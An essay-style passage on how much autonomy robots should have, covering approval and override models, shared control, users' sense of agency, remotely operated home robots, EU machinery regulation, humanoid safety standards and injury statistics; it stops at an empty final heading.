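At each step, the robot chooses both an action and a level of autonomy. An autonomy profile lists the levels the robot may use for each action in each situation. The robot estimates from past responses how likely a person is to approve or override an action, then looks for the plan with the lowest expected cost, including the cost of the person's help.

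If a is the chance of approval, the verified robot has a chance of a × T of reaching a particular new state, where T is the chance that its action leads there. It has a 1 − a chance of a refusal, which leaves it where it was. Under supervision, the chance of reaching the new state is

(1 − o) × T + o × H

where o is the chance of an override and H is the chance that the person brings the robot to that state after taking over.

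Suppose a hospital robot has to get through a door while minimizing the total time that it and the staff spend. Having a nurse open the door takes 40 seconds. Asking for approval takes 10 seconds, plus 15 if the nurse agrees and the robot goes through, or 40 if she refuses and opens the door herself. If nurses approve 90% of requests at a light door, the expected time is 10 + 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 40, or 27.5 seconds, so the robot should ask. If they approve only 20% at a heavy fire door, the expected time is 45 seconds, so the robot should leave that door to the nurse without asking for approval.

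Supervision might lower the expected cost further at the light door. If supervision costs 20, a takeover by the nurse adds 40, and she overrides the robot on 5% of trips, the expected cost is 22. But a robot that has never used this level can learn how often she would step in only by trying it. Basich and colleagues require the robot to get a person's permission before it tries a level that the profile forbids, which they call gated exploration. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020) also requires that plans use only levels that the profile allows.

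Supervision is worthwhile in this example if the override rate is below about 19%. To establish this with 95% confidence, the robot would need 15 trips without an override for each kind of door that behaves differently.

The model can also include the cost of changing levels, because the cost of a person's help can depend on the level the robot used just before. If the nurse has been elsewhere and needs 20 seconds to see what the robot is doing, the cost of supervision rises from 22 to 42, and having her open the door would have a lower cost. Basich and colleagues do not model how the handover itself happens, so somebody has to measure this delay separately.

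They analyse how the system converges on the right levels and report benefits in delivery and driving tasks. Most of this evidence comes from simulation, but they also integrated the system with a prototype self-driving car.

The method relies heavily on the quality of people's feedback. Basich and colleagues equate a robot's true competence with the highest level of autonomy it can handle without overrides. But a supervisor may stop overriding because the robot has improved or because she has stopped paying attention, and the robot receives the same signal in both cases. Endsley argues that reliable automation makes inattention more likely. The robot could therefore gain autonomy just as its supervisor became less able to notice mistakes. A supervisor who overrides too often would keep a capable robot at too low a level.

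Once a robot works unsupervised, it gets no feedback from people. If the hospital fits a stiffer spring to the light door, the nurses' approvals from the previous month don't reflect the change. Occasional supervised trips would help reveal such changes, but they would take some staff time.

A competence-aware system also has no risk budget. It minimises average cost, so the designers would have to guard against a rare, serious accident by giving the accident a very high cost or forbidding the relevant autonomy level in the profile. The staff could require a statistical test, like the one used to certify the sorting robot's settings, before they permit a new level.

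### Anticipating how a partner treats risk

People who share a task often coordinate without asking, because each can guess what the other will do. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) gave robots a model of how people choose when the outcome is uncertain.

Many robots assume that a person is most likely to choose the action with the highest average reward and sometimes picks another at random. Kwon and colleagues used cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics in which people distort both rewards and probabilities. It turns a gain R into a perceived value of R^α, and a loss of size L into −λL^β. If α is below 1, doubling a gain less than doubles its perceived value, and if λ is above 1, losses weigh more heavily. A probability p of a gain becomes

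w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

with a similar formula for losses. With γ at 0.6, for example, people treat a 5% chance roughly like a 13% chance.

In an online survey, 30 people imagined driving a rental car towards a yellow light. They would pay a late-return fine if they stopped and a $500 ticket if they ran a red light. Most chose to stop even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red, although driving on was better on average. Prospect theory predicted their choices there much better than the simpler model. When the chance was 95%, stopping was the better choice on average, and both models did equally well.

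The team then had people stack cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points and never fell, while an unstable one earned 105 points if it stood but collapsed 80% of the time. The unstable tower averaged 21 points, only one more than the stable one. Kwon and colleagues call the stable tower suboptimal, but many people would reasonably give up an average of one point for a guaranteed result.

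The simpler model can't predict that most people will choose the option with the lower average, so it was bound to do badly here. Prospect theory can predict this with only a small distortion. With α at 0.9 and undistorted probabilities, the stable tower has a perceived value of 14.8 and the unstable one 13.2. In a survey of 50 people, most did prefer the stable tower, but a model much simpler than prospect theory that included some risk aversion might have predicted this as well.

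Ten members of the Stanford community took part in the laboratory experiment, six of whom had used the robot before. After ten practice rounds, each built one tower with a robot that used the simpler model and one with a robot that used prospect theory. They built the stable tower in 75% of these trials. The robot with the simpler model predicted that they would build the unstable tower, and it often reached for the cup that the person wanted and then had to plan again.

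With the second robot, people finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance. The differences in time and distance were about 0.9 and 0.7 standard deviations of the paired differences, which would be sizeable effects if they held up in a larger group. The paper reports both as significant at the 5% level, but in a two-sided test the p-value for distance is just above 0.05. Participants also felt they worked more efficiently with the second robot, and slightly preferred it.

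Kwon and colleagues treat the shorter path as a sign that the robot is safer, because a robot that gets in someone's way has to move further. They did not measure contact force or how close the arm came to a hand. An arm could take a short path and still hit someone, so the result is better evidence of smoother teamwork than of lower risk.

The robot also needs the rewards and probabilities that the person is considering. The researchers set both in the experiment, but in a workshop somebody may avoid a task because of a sore wrist or a promise to a colleague, and the robot would have no figure for either. The extra parameters can fit chance patterns when data are scarce. The studies with people covered only single decisions. Kwon and colleagues found better predictions over longer sequences, but only in a simple grid world.

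## Household robots and how much control their users want

In a laboratory, researchers can judge a handover by how much work gets done, but the owner of a household robot may want to stay in charge even when that makes a chore slower. Psychologists call the feeling of controlling one's own actions and their consequences the sense of agency. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) cites research that links a greater sense of control in older adults to better physical and mental health. If that link is causal, a robot that does every chore well could still harm its owner's health by reducing their sense of control.

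### Four versions of one robot

Yang and colleagues surveyed 21 people at an American university, 18 women among them and all aged 18 to 34. Few had everyday experience with robots. The participants watched a 90-second video of Stretch, a wheeled robot with one arm, doing household jobs, then read about four versions of it and imagined using each. For each version, they rated six statements about control, intention, predictability, free will, decision-making and responsibility from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average of the six ratings is the agency score.

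| Version | Acts by itself | Who programs or steers it | Predicted agency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous | Yes | The manufacturer | 1.5 |
| User-programmed | Yes | The user, by demonstration | 2.5 |
| Steered by a professional | No | A remote operator | 1.4 |
| Steered by the user | No | The user | 3.4 |

The predicted scores come from a statistical model that Yang and colleagues fitted to the ratings. Leaving out trust, it is

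score = 3.365 − 0.865A − 1.996T + 0.980AT

where A is 1 if the robot acts by itself and 0 if somebody steers it. T is 1 if a third party is involved, either as the manufacturer who programs the robot or as the professional who steers it. For the fully autonomous robot both are 1, so the score is 3.365 − 0.865 − 1.996 + 0.980, or about 1.5.

The positive last term means that the combined loss is smaller than the sum of the two separate losses. Letting the robot act by itself lowers the score by 0.87 if the user is in charge but makes almost no difference if a third party is. The ratings of the two third-party robots did not differ significantly. Putting a third party in charge lowers the score by 2.0 for a robot that somebody steers and by 1.0 for one that acts by itself.

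The user-programmed robot acts by itself, yet it scores a point higher than the fully autonomous one. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that a robot can gain autonomy without people losing control, as Bradshaw and colleagues had also argued.

I would be wrong to read too much into that point.

The abstract describes agency as "highly preserved" with this robot, but 2.5 is below the neutral point of a scale from 1 to 5. Participants also learned from the description that they could take over with a controller if they disliked what the robot was doing. The fully autonomous robot had no such controller and could start chores without a command, so some of the gap may come from being able to override the robot rather than from having taught it.

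Trust in the third party adds 1.25 points, which brings the professionally steered robot to 2.6, the same as the user-programmed one. The 1.25 estimate is rough (95% confidence interval about 0.5 to 2.0). Yang and colleagues also inferred trust from what participants wrote about their ratings, so people who already liked the idea of an operator may have been more likely to mention trust.

### Which chores people would hand over

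The participants then ranked the four robots for a series of chores. Two simple chores were watering plants and fetching the mail while the user is away. Feeding the dog and playing board games with an ill mother involved company or care. In the other two, preparing a snack for a child with allergies and fetching prescribed medicine after surgery, a mistake could harm someone's health. Yang and colleagues dropped two further chores because participants misunderstood them or made different assumptions about them.

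People wanted to be more involved when the possible consequences were more severe, and more involved with a robot helper than with a human one. Over 90% of those who described the plants and the mail as low-risk ranked one of the two robots that act by themselves as their first choice. More than a third of participants raised concerns about security or trust, such as a stranger reading the address on a parcel.

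For the dog and the board games, people most often wanted to steer the robot themselves. They disagreed about the second choice. One person compared a remote operator to a pet sitter, and some thought the mother would feel less lonely if a human were operating the robot. But 43% ranked the user-programmed robot above the operator, including everyone who said they distrusted third parties (about a fifth of the group, or roughly four people).

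For the snack and the medicine, participants overwhelmingly ranked the robot they would steer themselves first and the fully autonomous one last. Half of them mentioned the high risk and a wish for more agency.

Participants rated how severe the consequences could be, but not how likely each robot was to make a mistake, and a risk budget depends on both. Suppose an autonomous robot picks up the wrong jar once in 10,000 snacks, and a distracted parent steering from the office does so once in 1,000. The user-steered robot, which people preferred, would then be ten times as dangerous for the child. A few participants did rank it lower because they doubted their own ability to control it.

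Ratings like these are reasonable evidence of what people expect from a robot, which affects whether they would buy one, but they don't show how people would use it. Steering a robot can be slow, as the operators of the frame-building robots found, and a parent who has spent 20 minutes guiding a gripper around a jam jar might rank the options differently. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that participants responded to descriptions rather than experience, and they recommend further studies with working robots and with physically disabled people.

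### Assistive arms and feeding robots in use

A person who can't lift a spoon loses more by turning down a robot's help than a healthy student does. Still, some people with motor impairments have preferred to keep control even though it took extra effort.

*The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) describes a three-week study by Kim and colleagues in which people with spinal cord injuries compared steering an assistive arm with letting it work autonomously. Full autonomy took significantly less effort, but participants were, on average, more satisfied with manual control at the end. This is stronger evidence than a survey because the participants had experienced the extra work. In a study of robot-assisted feeding by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, participants also tended to prefer modes that took more effort but gave them more control.

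*Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (2024) asked people with limited use of their arms how much automation they wanted, from 0 for complete manual control to 10 for complete automation. The most common answer was 5, others were spread over the lower levels, and nobody chose the highest ones. The participants wanted to remain independent of technical devices but agreed that some automation would be helpful or even essential.

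One possible reason, cited in *Understanding Shared Control for Assistive Robotic Arms* (2023), is that people with motor impairments may experience an autonomous robot as one more outside agent to rely on. Someone who switches from depending on a caregiver at mealtimes to depending on a machine gets help but does not necessarily become more independent.

Manual control can also reduce independence. A gripper can move in three directions and turn about three axes, but a two-dimensional joystick controls only two of these six at a time, so the user has to keep switching what the joystick does. Three people who used a Kinova Jaco arm every day reported that this switching had made them give up using it for basic tasks such as eating and rely on caregivers instead. More automation might have let them do more of these tasks without help.

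There is also evidence that people accept a largely autonomous feeding robot. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) describes a robot that used vision to pick up food and deliver it, while the user gave instructions through a screen. After tests with nine able-bodied people and eight who had difficulty feeding themselves, its developers concluded that the robot was safe, convenient and easy to use. But their finding doesn't show that the users would have chosen it over a slower robot that gave them more control.

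Studies differ on whether users want more help from a robot when a task is difficult. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) cites evidence that users prefer more assistance with hard tasks, even though it gives them less control. Yang and colleagues cite a study in which users wanted the robot to have more autonomy for simple tasks and less for complex ones. The two results may concern different kinds of difficulty. People may welcome help with a movement that is tiring to steer, but want to keep control of a job that the robot could easily get wrong. Some tasks, such as eating with a robot arm, are difficult in both ways.

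### Blending two commands

Between manual control and full autonomy, software can combine the user's command with the robot's own to produce a single movement. Dragan and Srinivasa formalised this kind of shared control as policy blending. In the notation that Collier and colleagues use, the formula is

a_output = α × a_robot + (1 − α) × a_user

where each a is a velocity and α is the robot's share of control. If the user steers straight ahead at 10 cm/s and the robot steers left at 10 cm/s, α = 0.25 gives 7.5 cm/s ahead and 2.5 cm/s to the left.

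Some papers instead define α as the person's share. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020), for example, fixes it at 0.5. An equal split can be unsafe. If the user steers left around a glass and the robot steers right around it, the sideways movements cancel out and the gripper goes straight into the glass. Because two safe commands can combine into a dangerous one, any limit on risk has to apply to the blended command.

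Many systems give the robot more control (a higher α) as their estimate of what the user is reaching for becomes more certain. *SAPS* (2026) blends a person's steering with commands from a pretrained model that turns images and instructions into movements. It compares three other rules for setting the blend: letting the person take over, always using a 50/50 blend, and setting the weight by how closely the two commands agree in direction.

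Users don't necessarily want the rule that performs best. Gopinath, Jain and Argall let people customise how their control was blended with the robot's. According to Collier and colleagues, these users chose settings that performed worse than the optimal one, even after trying it. *SAPS* describes what appears to be the same study, with 17 participants, four of whom had spinal cord injuries, and reports that some preferred keeping control to getting better performance.

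Collier and colleagues measured the trade-off with 24 people, who used a joystick to guide a seven-jointed arm towards an object. They set α to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 without telling participants the value. As α rose, people agreed less with statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm."

Greater agency went with longer, less efficient paths (correlation 0.52). This relationship is moderate, with one measure accounting for about 27% of the variation in the other. The test overstates the certainty because it treats 120 trials from only 24 people as independent. Some trials with a high α combined a nearly optimal path with an agency score above neutral, so an efficient path doesn't always mean low agency for the user.

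Even at α = 1, the arm moved only while the person was using the joystick, and the joystick set the speed. Participants could therefore stop the robot by letting go, so this "full autonomy" left them more control than the kind in Yang and colleagues' survey.

In another part of the experiment, participants set α themselves with a dial. The average setting was near 0.5 in 54% of the 192 trials, but the dial started at 0.5, and in two-thirds of trials participants didn't change it during the task. In about 39 trials the average was around 1 (full assistance), and in about nine it was exactly 0 (no assistance), so people who moved away from the middle chose full assistance more often than none. This fits the survey's finding that people hand over low-risk chores more readily, since both tasks were harmless grasping exercises.

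An earlier user study, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), compared blending with a method in which the robot starts helping before it has identified the object the user wants. For example, if every object on the table is further forward, the robot can start moving forward at once. Users finished faster with this method but were divided over which they preferred. This surprised the researchers because earlier work had linked faster completion to greater satisfaction, even when users had less control.

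One participant complained that the robot had made unexpected movements. Another let it do most of the work and steered only to correct its choice of object. This person never steered in one direction, because the robot's movements in that direction suited every object. Losing control evidently bothers people less when the robot does what they intended to do.

Collier and colleagues propose measuring this while the robot is working, using the angle between the user's command and the arm's actual movement. In the numerical example above, the angle is about 18°. Larger angles tended to go with lower agency scores. A designer could set a limit on the angle and reduce α whenever the robot exceeded it, but the experiment did not test this. The limit would also need an exception for emergencies, when the robot may have to move sharply away from where the user is steering.

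### A remote operator in the home

Companies that sell household robots have added a remote operator to this arrangement. In October 2025, the robotics company 1X opened orders for NEO, a soft-bodied humanoid that costs $20,000, and planned the first deliveries for 2026, mainly in the United States. The company's launch statement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), describes a robot that can open doors, fetch items and turn off lights from the first day. For a chore it doesn't know, the owner can schedule a "1X Expert" to guide it remotely, which also helps it learn. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026), published in *Fortune* in February 2026, reported that NEO still needed help.

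SMARTmania's Czech article *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* explains that the Expert is a 1X employee in the United States who steers NEO with a virtual-reality headset. The owner books a session and then grants the employee access by voice or phone. Lights around the robot's ears change colour while the employee is connected. Owners can also steer NEO themselves with an app and a headset. NEO is not allowed to cook at first, so an early owner could not ask it to cook for a child with allergies.

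An operator can supply judgement the robot lacks, such as recognising an unfamiliar garment or deciding what to do next, but this doesn't remove errors of balance or grip. In an early press trial with a person steering throughout, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from a fridge and two minutes to fold one item of clothing. It also nearly fell while closing a dishwasher.

Weave Robotics uses remote staff more sparingly for Isaac 0, a $7,999 robot that folds laundry. When a garment is difficult or the robot makes a mistake it can't fix, a specialist takes over for 5 to 10 seconds, according to eWeek's *Weave’s $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help*. The specialist can see through cameras on the robot's head and wrists.

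The length of an intervention affects privacy as well as labour costs. An operator steering NEO through 30 garments at two minutes each could look around the room for an hour. If Isaac 0 needed a ten-second correction for five of the garments, its specialist would need less than a minute of video. But an owner can easily approve a one-hour session in advance, and would have to stay near the robot to approve every ten-second correction. Granting permanent permission would save the owner that effort, but the owner would lose some control over who looks into the home and when.

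1X promises to blur people in the video that NEO's operators see, and it lets owners mark areas the robot may not enter. SMARTmania points out that blurring a face doesn't hide the letters on a table, and that a robot barred from the bathroom can't clean it. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that the operator can also hear through the robot. Isaac 1, Weave's mobile successor to Isaac 0, has a more direct safeguard. New Atlas reports that it can physically disable its cameras when they are not in use.

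The sessions also produce training data for the company. 1X says that it doesn't sell this data or use it to build profiles of owners, and that owners can opt out. But TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes an expert who warns that once a company has trained a model on sensitive data, fully undoing the effect is virtually impossible. An owner who opts out later could therefore stop future sharing more easily than reverse what the model has already learned.

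Yang and colleagues' results suggest that operators could also reduce the owner's sense of agency, but their estimate of two points doesn't transfer directly to NEO. The professional in their survey could log in whenever the robot was on, while a 1X employee needs an appointment and the owner's permission. That permission might reduce the loss. But when NEO works alone, it runs the manufacturer's program, the other arrangement that scored poorly. The survey's compromise was a robot that learns from its owner, whereas in 1X's launch statement the company's staff teach the robot.

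1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, hopes to make NEO fully autonomous eventually, so the operators may be temporary. An opinion piece in The Robot Report argues for making remote labor the main product, with workers using robots to clean homes and help in eldercare. The loss of privacy and agency would then be permanent. In its launch statement, 1X doesn't say what share of chores need an Expert or how often those chores go wrong. An owner would need both figures to judge how many mistakes an hour of being watched prevents.

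## EU machinery law and the safety standard for humanoid robots

The owner of a household robot can see how well it folds towels but can hardly judge how safe it is, so owners and workers depend on what the law requires a manufacturer to show before a sale. Suppose a company wants to sell a two-legged robot in the European Union (EU) in 2027. The robot is 1.7 m tall, weighs 60 kg and carries crates around a warehouse where people also work.

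The main law is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which covers machinery and applies from 20 January 2027. It replaces a 2006 directive, but robots that manufacturers have placed on the market under the directive before the regulation applies can stay on sale.

### What the manufacturer has to show

The manufacturer must assess the robot's risks, meet the safety requirements in the regulation's Annex III, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark. By signing, the manufacturer takes responsibility for compliance.

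The risk assessment starts with the robot's intended use and any misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, such as loading it with a crate that is too heavy. The manufacturer then identifies the hazards, estimates how likely and how severe an injury could be, and decides whether to reduce the risk. The regulation requires the manufacturer to first try to remove a hazard by design, for example by making the body lighter, then add protective measures, such as a sensor that detects people, and finally warn users only about the risk that remains.

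For robots that change their behaviour after the sale and work at varying levels of autonomy, the assessment must include hazards from any change that the manufacturer intends and can foresee at the time of sale. If the warehouse robot will learn faster routes, the manufacturer has to consider what happens when it takes a corner more quickly. Because the assessment can't cover unforeseen changes, the regulation also restricts the control system. The robot must not act outside its defined task and movement space, and neither the robot nor its operators may change its settings in a way that could create a hazard. It must also be possible to correct the robot at any time.

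The control system must record data on safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep that data available for a year. The data is kept only to demonstrate compliance when an authority asks for it, so this rule doesn't give an injured worker access to it.

Under the rules on contact with people, moving parts must not create a risk of contact that could lead to an accident. Where such a risk persists, they need guards or protective devices. The measures must suit the situation, whether people only share a space with the robot or work with it directly. They must also address psychological stress, which the force limits for factory arms do not cover.

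The regulation sets no numerical limit on risk, so the manufacturer has to judge how much risk is too much, given the law's aim of a "high level of protection". The numbers engineers use, such as contact forces and performance levels, come from standards.

Where relevant, the regulation requires an autonomous mobile machine to have a supervisory function, which sends information and alerts to a person elsewhere. The supervisor can use this function only to stop the robot, start it or move it to a safe position. They can't use it to guide the robot through a difficult job, as 1X's staff do with NEO. The supervisor must be able to see the robot and its working area, and the robot must not be able to operate if the function is inactive. Separate rules for remote steering require the machine to stop immediately if the driver loses control or the signal fails.

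The regulation also tells manufacturers to avoid giving operators monitoring work that requires long periods of concentration. This fits Endsley's objection about people overseeing reliable automation.

### Why a safe stop can make the robot fall

When a factory arm loses power, its brakes can hold it still. A two-legged robot stays upright by constantly measuring its tilt and adjusting its joints, so it needs power even to stand. If its joints go limp, it collapses. If brakes lock its joints, it stays up only if its centre of mass is above its feet and it isn't moving too fast. If they lock in the middle of a stride, it will probably topple.

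A simple model gives an idea of the danger. If the warehouse robot falls like a stiff pole of length L, pivoting at its feet, the speed of its head after it has tipped by an angle θ is

v = √(3gL(1 − cos θ))

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². With L at 1.7 m, the head moves at about 3.8 m/s when the robot has tipped by 45°, and at about 7 m/s when it reaches the floor. The fall releases about 500 joules, roughly 50 times the energy of a 10 kg arm moving at 1.4 m/s. A limp robot would land closer to its feet, but it would be harder to predict where its arms and the crate would go.

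The fall also takes time, about 1.2 seconds for the stiff robot starting from a tilt of 5°. Somebody who doesn't notice and keeps walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers about 2 m in that time. To be sure of missing this person, the robot would have to be about 3.7 m away when its power failed. The factory arm in the earlier example needed only about 1 m of separation.

The European Union's rules on stopping partly allow for this problem. A machine's motors must normally lose power once it has stopped, but they may stay powered if the operation requires it and the stop is monitored. An emergency stop must not create additional risks, and it may trigger protective movements, such as kneeling. The general rules on stopping do not apply to a mobile machine's travel. Instead, the manufacturer must ensure that the machine can brake and stop safely under all permitted loads, speeds and ground conditions.

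The regulation is harder to meet when a battery runs flat or a cable breaks, because an interruption of the power supply must not lead to a hazardous situation. The machine must also be stable enough not to fall over, and must not drop anything it is holding. A two-legged robot can't fully meet these requirements without power. Where the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the regulation requires the manufacturer only to come as close to it as possible. For example, a second battery could power the robot long enough for it to kneel.

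The second battery wouldn't help if the fault were in the balancing software. The monitor for the camera-guided arm can always make the arm safe by stopping it, but the humanoid needs working sensors, computers and motors until it is on the ground. Its designers therefore have to limit the failure rate of the balance system, as they would for a brake.

Keeping people away from the robot is more reliable, but it also stops the robot from working alongside them. Depending on the risk assessment, an autonomous mobile machine must work in an enclosed zone, detect people and obstacles near it, or both. A fence more than 1.7 m beyond the robot's path would protect everyone outside it if the robot toppled, though perhaps not from a flying crate.

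### When an outside body has to check

For most machines, the manufacturer can carry out the whole conformity assessment. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists the six categories for which the regulation requires an outside check. They include vehicle lifts and two kinds of safety system "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Humanoid robots are not a separate category, so whether one needs an outside check depends on the type of safety system it has.

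| Safety system in the warehouse robot | Who checks it |
|---|---|
| Built-in system that does not use machine learning | The robot's manufacturer |
| Person detector from another company, without machine learning | The detector's manufacturer if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, otherwise an outside body |
| Self-evolving system that uses machine learning, built in or bought separately | An outside body |

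The outside organisation, called a notified body, can examine a sample of the design, assess the manufacturer's quality system or inspect each unit. For a built-in learned system, the requirement covers only that system, so the notified body could approve the software that detects people without assessing whether the robot's legs are strong enough.

The regulation's definitions don't include "self-evolving". A robot that continues to learn in the warehouse clearly fits the term. The neural networks in Thumm and colleagues' camera system learn from recordings, after which their settings stay fixed. A manufacturer could argue that such a network no longer evolves, while a safety inspector might reply that its behaviour still came from machine learning. The inspector's reading offers more protection, because a fixed network can make the same rare mistakes as one that is still learning.

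It may also be unclear whether balancing counts as a safety function, which the regulation defines as a function that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase the risk. A manufacturer might claim that a learned balance controller exists only to make the robot walk. That claim would be hard to defend if the risk assessment relied on the same controller to make the robot kneel after a fault.

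The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can add a category of machine to the list if it presents a serious inherent risk and meets at least one further condition, such as a lack of suitable standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology. Humanoids arguably meet both of these further conditions, so the Commission could require outside checks if it judged the risk serious.

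### How the AI Act now treats machinery

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk, which can include safety components in products. The act originally listed machinery law in Section A of its Annex I, so such a component in a robot would have had to meet both laws' requirements.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, dated 8 July 2026, moves machinery to Section B. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* gives its number as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Only a few provisions of the AI Act now apply directly to machinery. EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk organisation, explains that manufacturers should not, in principle, need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act.

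The Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements, including its rules on quality management and on monitoring products after their sale, and provide a consistent level of protection. They must apply by 2 August 2028, the date the AI Act's own requirements for AI in products take effect.

A robot sold in 2027 will therefore have to comply with the Machinery Regulation, but not yet with the additional requirements for high-risk AI. If the Commission uses all the time it has, this gap will last about 18 months. Neither the Omnibus nor the AI Act sets a numerical limit on the risk from machinery. The AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no figure.

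Industry groups wanted the change because they saw the two assessments as duplication. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) claims that the change saves a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in the first year, but DIGITALEUROPE is a trade association with an interest in the outcome. Whether workers lose any protection depends mainly on how faithfully the Commission transfers the AI Act's requirements.

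The Omnibus also clarifies that an AI system performs a safety function under the AI Act only if its intended purpose, as its provider determines it, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI that only automates a task or improves performance does not count. A manufacturer who described balancing purely as a matter of performance might therefore avoid the new requirements, even though a 60 kg robot could fall on somebody if balancing failed.

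### A standard due in 2028

Standards usually turn general legal requirements into measurable ones. If a product meets a harmonised standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. No such standard exists for two-legged warehouse robots.

BSI, the British standards body, published a proposal explaining the gap in standards for robots that balance themselves. The standard for driverless trucks excludes them. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks created when they move around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not cover industrial workplaces. A copy of the proposal from MTA, a British manufacturing association, adds that companies are already using self-balancing robots. ISO is also drafting a standard for other industrial mobile robots, but it excludes self-balancing robots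 too.

The planned safety standard for humanoid robots is ISO 25785-1. Its draft applies to industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", which ISO defines to mean that they need active control to stay balanced and may become unstable without power. These include robots with two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. The draft covers them only if they work on the ground, in places where public access is restricted or prohibited.

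The draft excludes household robots and any robot whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator. It apparently still covers a robot that usually walks by itself but is sometimes steered remotely. Part 1 deals only with the robot. ISO plans a separate Part 2 on integrating robots into a workplace, which would presumably have to cover the crates, the floor and the distance to the nearest workbench, among other things.

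Work on the safety standard for humanoid robots began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group. That timeline points to completion around mid-2028. By June 2026, ISO had begun consulting its committee on a draft, which still had to go through a wider round of comments and voting, and then final approval. The group's members debate the draft line by line. Novanta describes the central difficulty as designing safety systems "for machines that can lose stability".

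DIN, the German standards body, lists a European version of the ISO standard, begun in January 2026. Even after ISO publishes its standard, manufacturers won't benefit from the legal presumption until the EU has published a reference to the European version. If the standards organisations miss their deadline, the Commission can, under certain conditions, write common specifications that give manufacturers the same presumption.

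In the meantime, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), manufacturers must base their risk assessments on current technical standards, and should also consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability. The warehouse robot's manufacturer could borrow the contact limits for factory arms, the performance levels for safety controls and the methods that driverless trucks use to detect people. None of these would limit how often the robot may fall or how hard it may land, so the manufacturer has to choose those limits and defend them. If the robot has no learned safety system, no outside body has to approve them before the robot is sold.

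### A dispute over impact tests

When a manufacturer checks its own product, safety depends heavily on its safety engineers and on whether executives listen to them. This is the issue in a lawsuit against Figure AI, an American company that builds humanoid robots. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

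Gruendel alleges that the company dismissed him in September 2025 after he warned executives that its robots could fracture a human skull. Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* reports Gruendel's claim that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door. Gruendel also says he prepared a safety plan for two prospective investors and that the company "gutted" it the month a large investment round closed.

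Figure AI says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance. It calls his allegations false and says it will discredit them in court. The reports from November 2025 cover only the filing and the company's response, and contain no court findings on the tests, the plan or the reason for the dismissal.

The lawsuit's most specific allegation, as Kalil reports in *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, is that in impact tests, Figure's F.02 robot produced more than 20 times the force at which people feel pain. That threshold varies by body part. With the limits that Behrens and colleagues propose for blunt impacts, 20 times would be 1,400 N for the jaw and 6,600 N for the palm. The result also depends on the test set-up, as it does in tests of factory arms.

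Even an undisputed force measurement wouldn't show how often the robot might hit someone. Kalil also reports an allegation that the robots couldn't reliably sense people nearby. If both the force and sensing claims are true, the risk is much greater than the force alone would suggest. A strong robot that senses people well could still be acceptable in a warehouse, as a forklift is.

Figure AI could settle part of the dispute by publishing its test methods and results, or by letting an independent laboratory repeat the tests. EU law might not require either before a sale. A manufacturer must keep evidence for the authorities, but a buyer would see only the declaration and the instructions for use, which must cover any remaining risks.

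### What injury records can and can't show

Accident records could provide a check that doesn't depend on the manufacturer. The Machinery Regulation requires EU countries to send the Commission data every five years on accidents, safety defects and serious "close calls", with the first set due by July 2025. The data must cover machines on the list for stricter assessment and any others whose absence from the list concerns a country. Sources include European Statistics on Accidents at Work, the European Injury Database and the Safety Gate alert system.

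The Commission uses this information to decide which kinds of machine need stricter checks. It must also report whether the data are sufficient and suitable for comparisons, which is a sensible precaution because accident counts are easy to misread. The first report is due by 20 July 2026.

A risk budget requires data on exposure as well as a count of injuries. Ten injuries a year would be alarming among 1,000 robots but much less so among 100,000. The number of robots is also a poor measure of exposure if some work behind fences and others hand tools to people. Comparing levels of autonomy would also require records of whether the robot was acting alone, following a remote operator or waiting for an answer when the accident happened, which an ordinary accident report may leave out.

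New machines also have little operating history. If 200 humanoids each work 2,000 hours in a year and injure nobody, they have logged 400,000 hours without an injury. Robots that injure someone 7.5 times per million hours on average would still have about a 5% chance of injuring nobody in that time. Supporting a limit of one injury per million hours with 95% confidence would require about three million hours without an injury, equivalent to 1,500 robots working for a year.

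Early records may also reflect unusually careful use. If a company first puts its humanoids behind a fence with trained staff, a year without injuries is weak evidence of what will happen once the fence is removed. Close calls are more frequent than injuries, so they could reveal a problem sooner, but only if workers notice and report them. A robot's fall in an empty aisle should count as a close call.

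### Who should choose the acceptable risk

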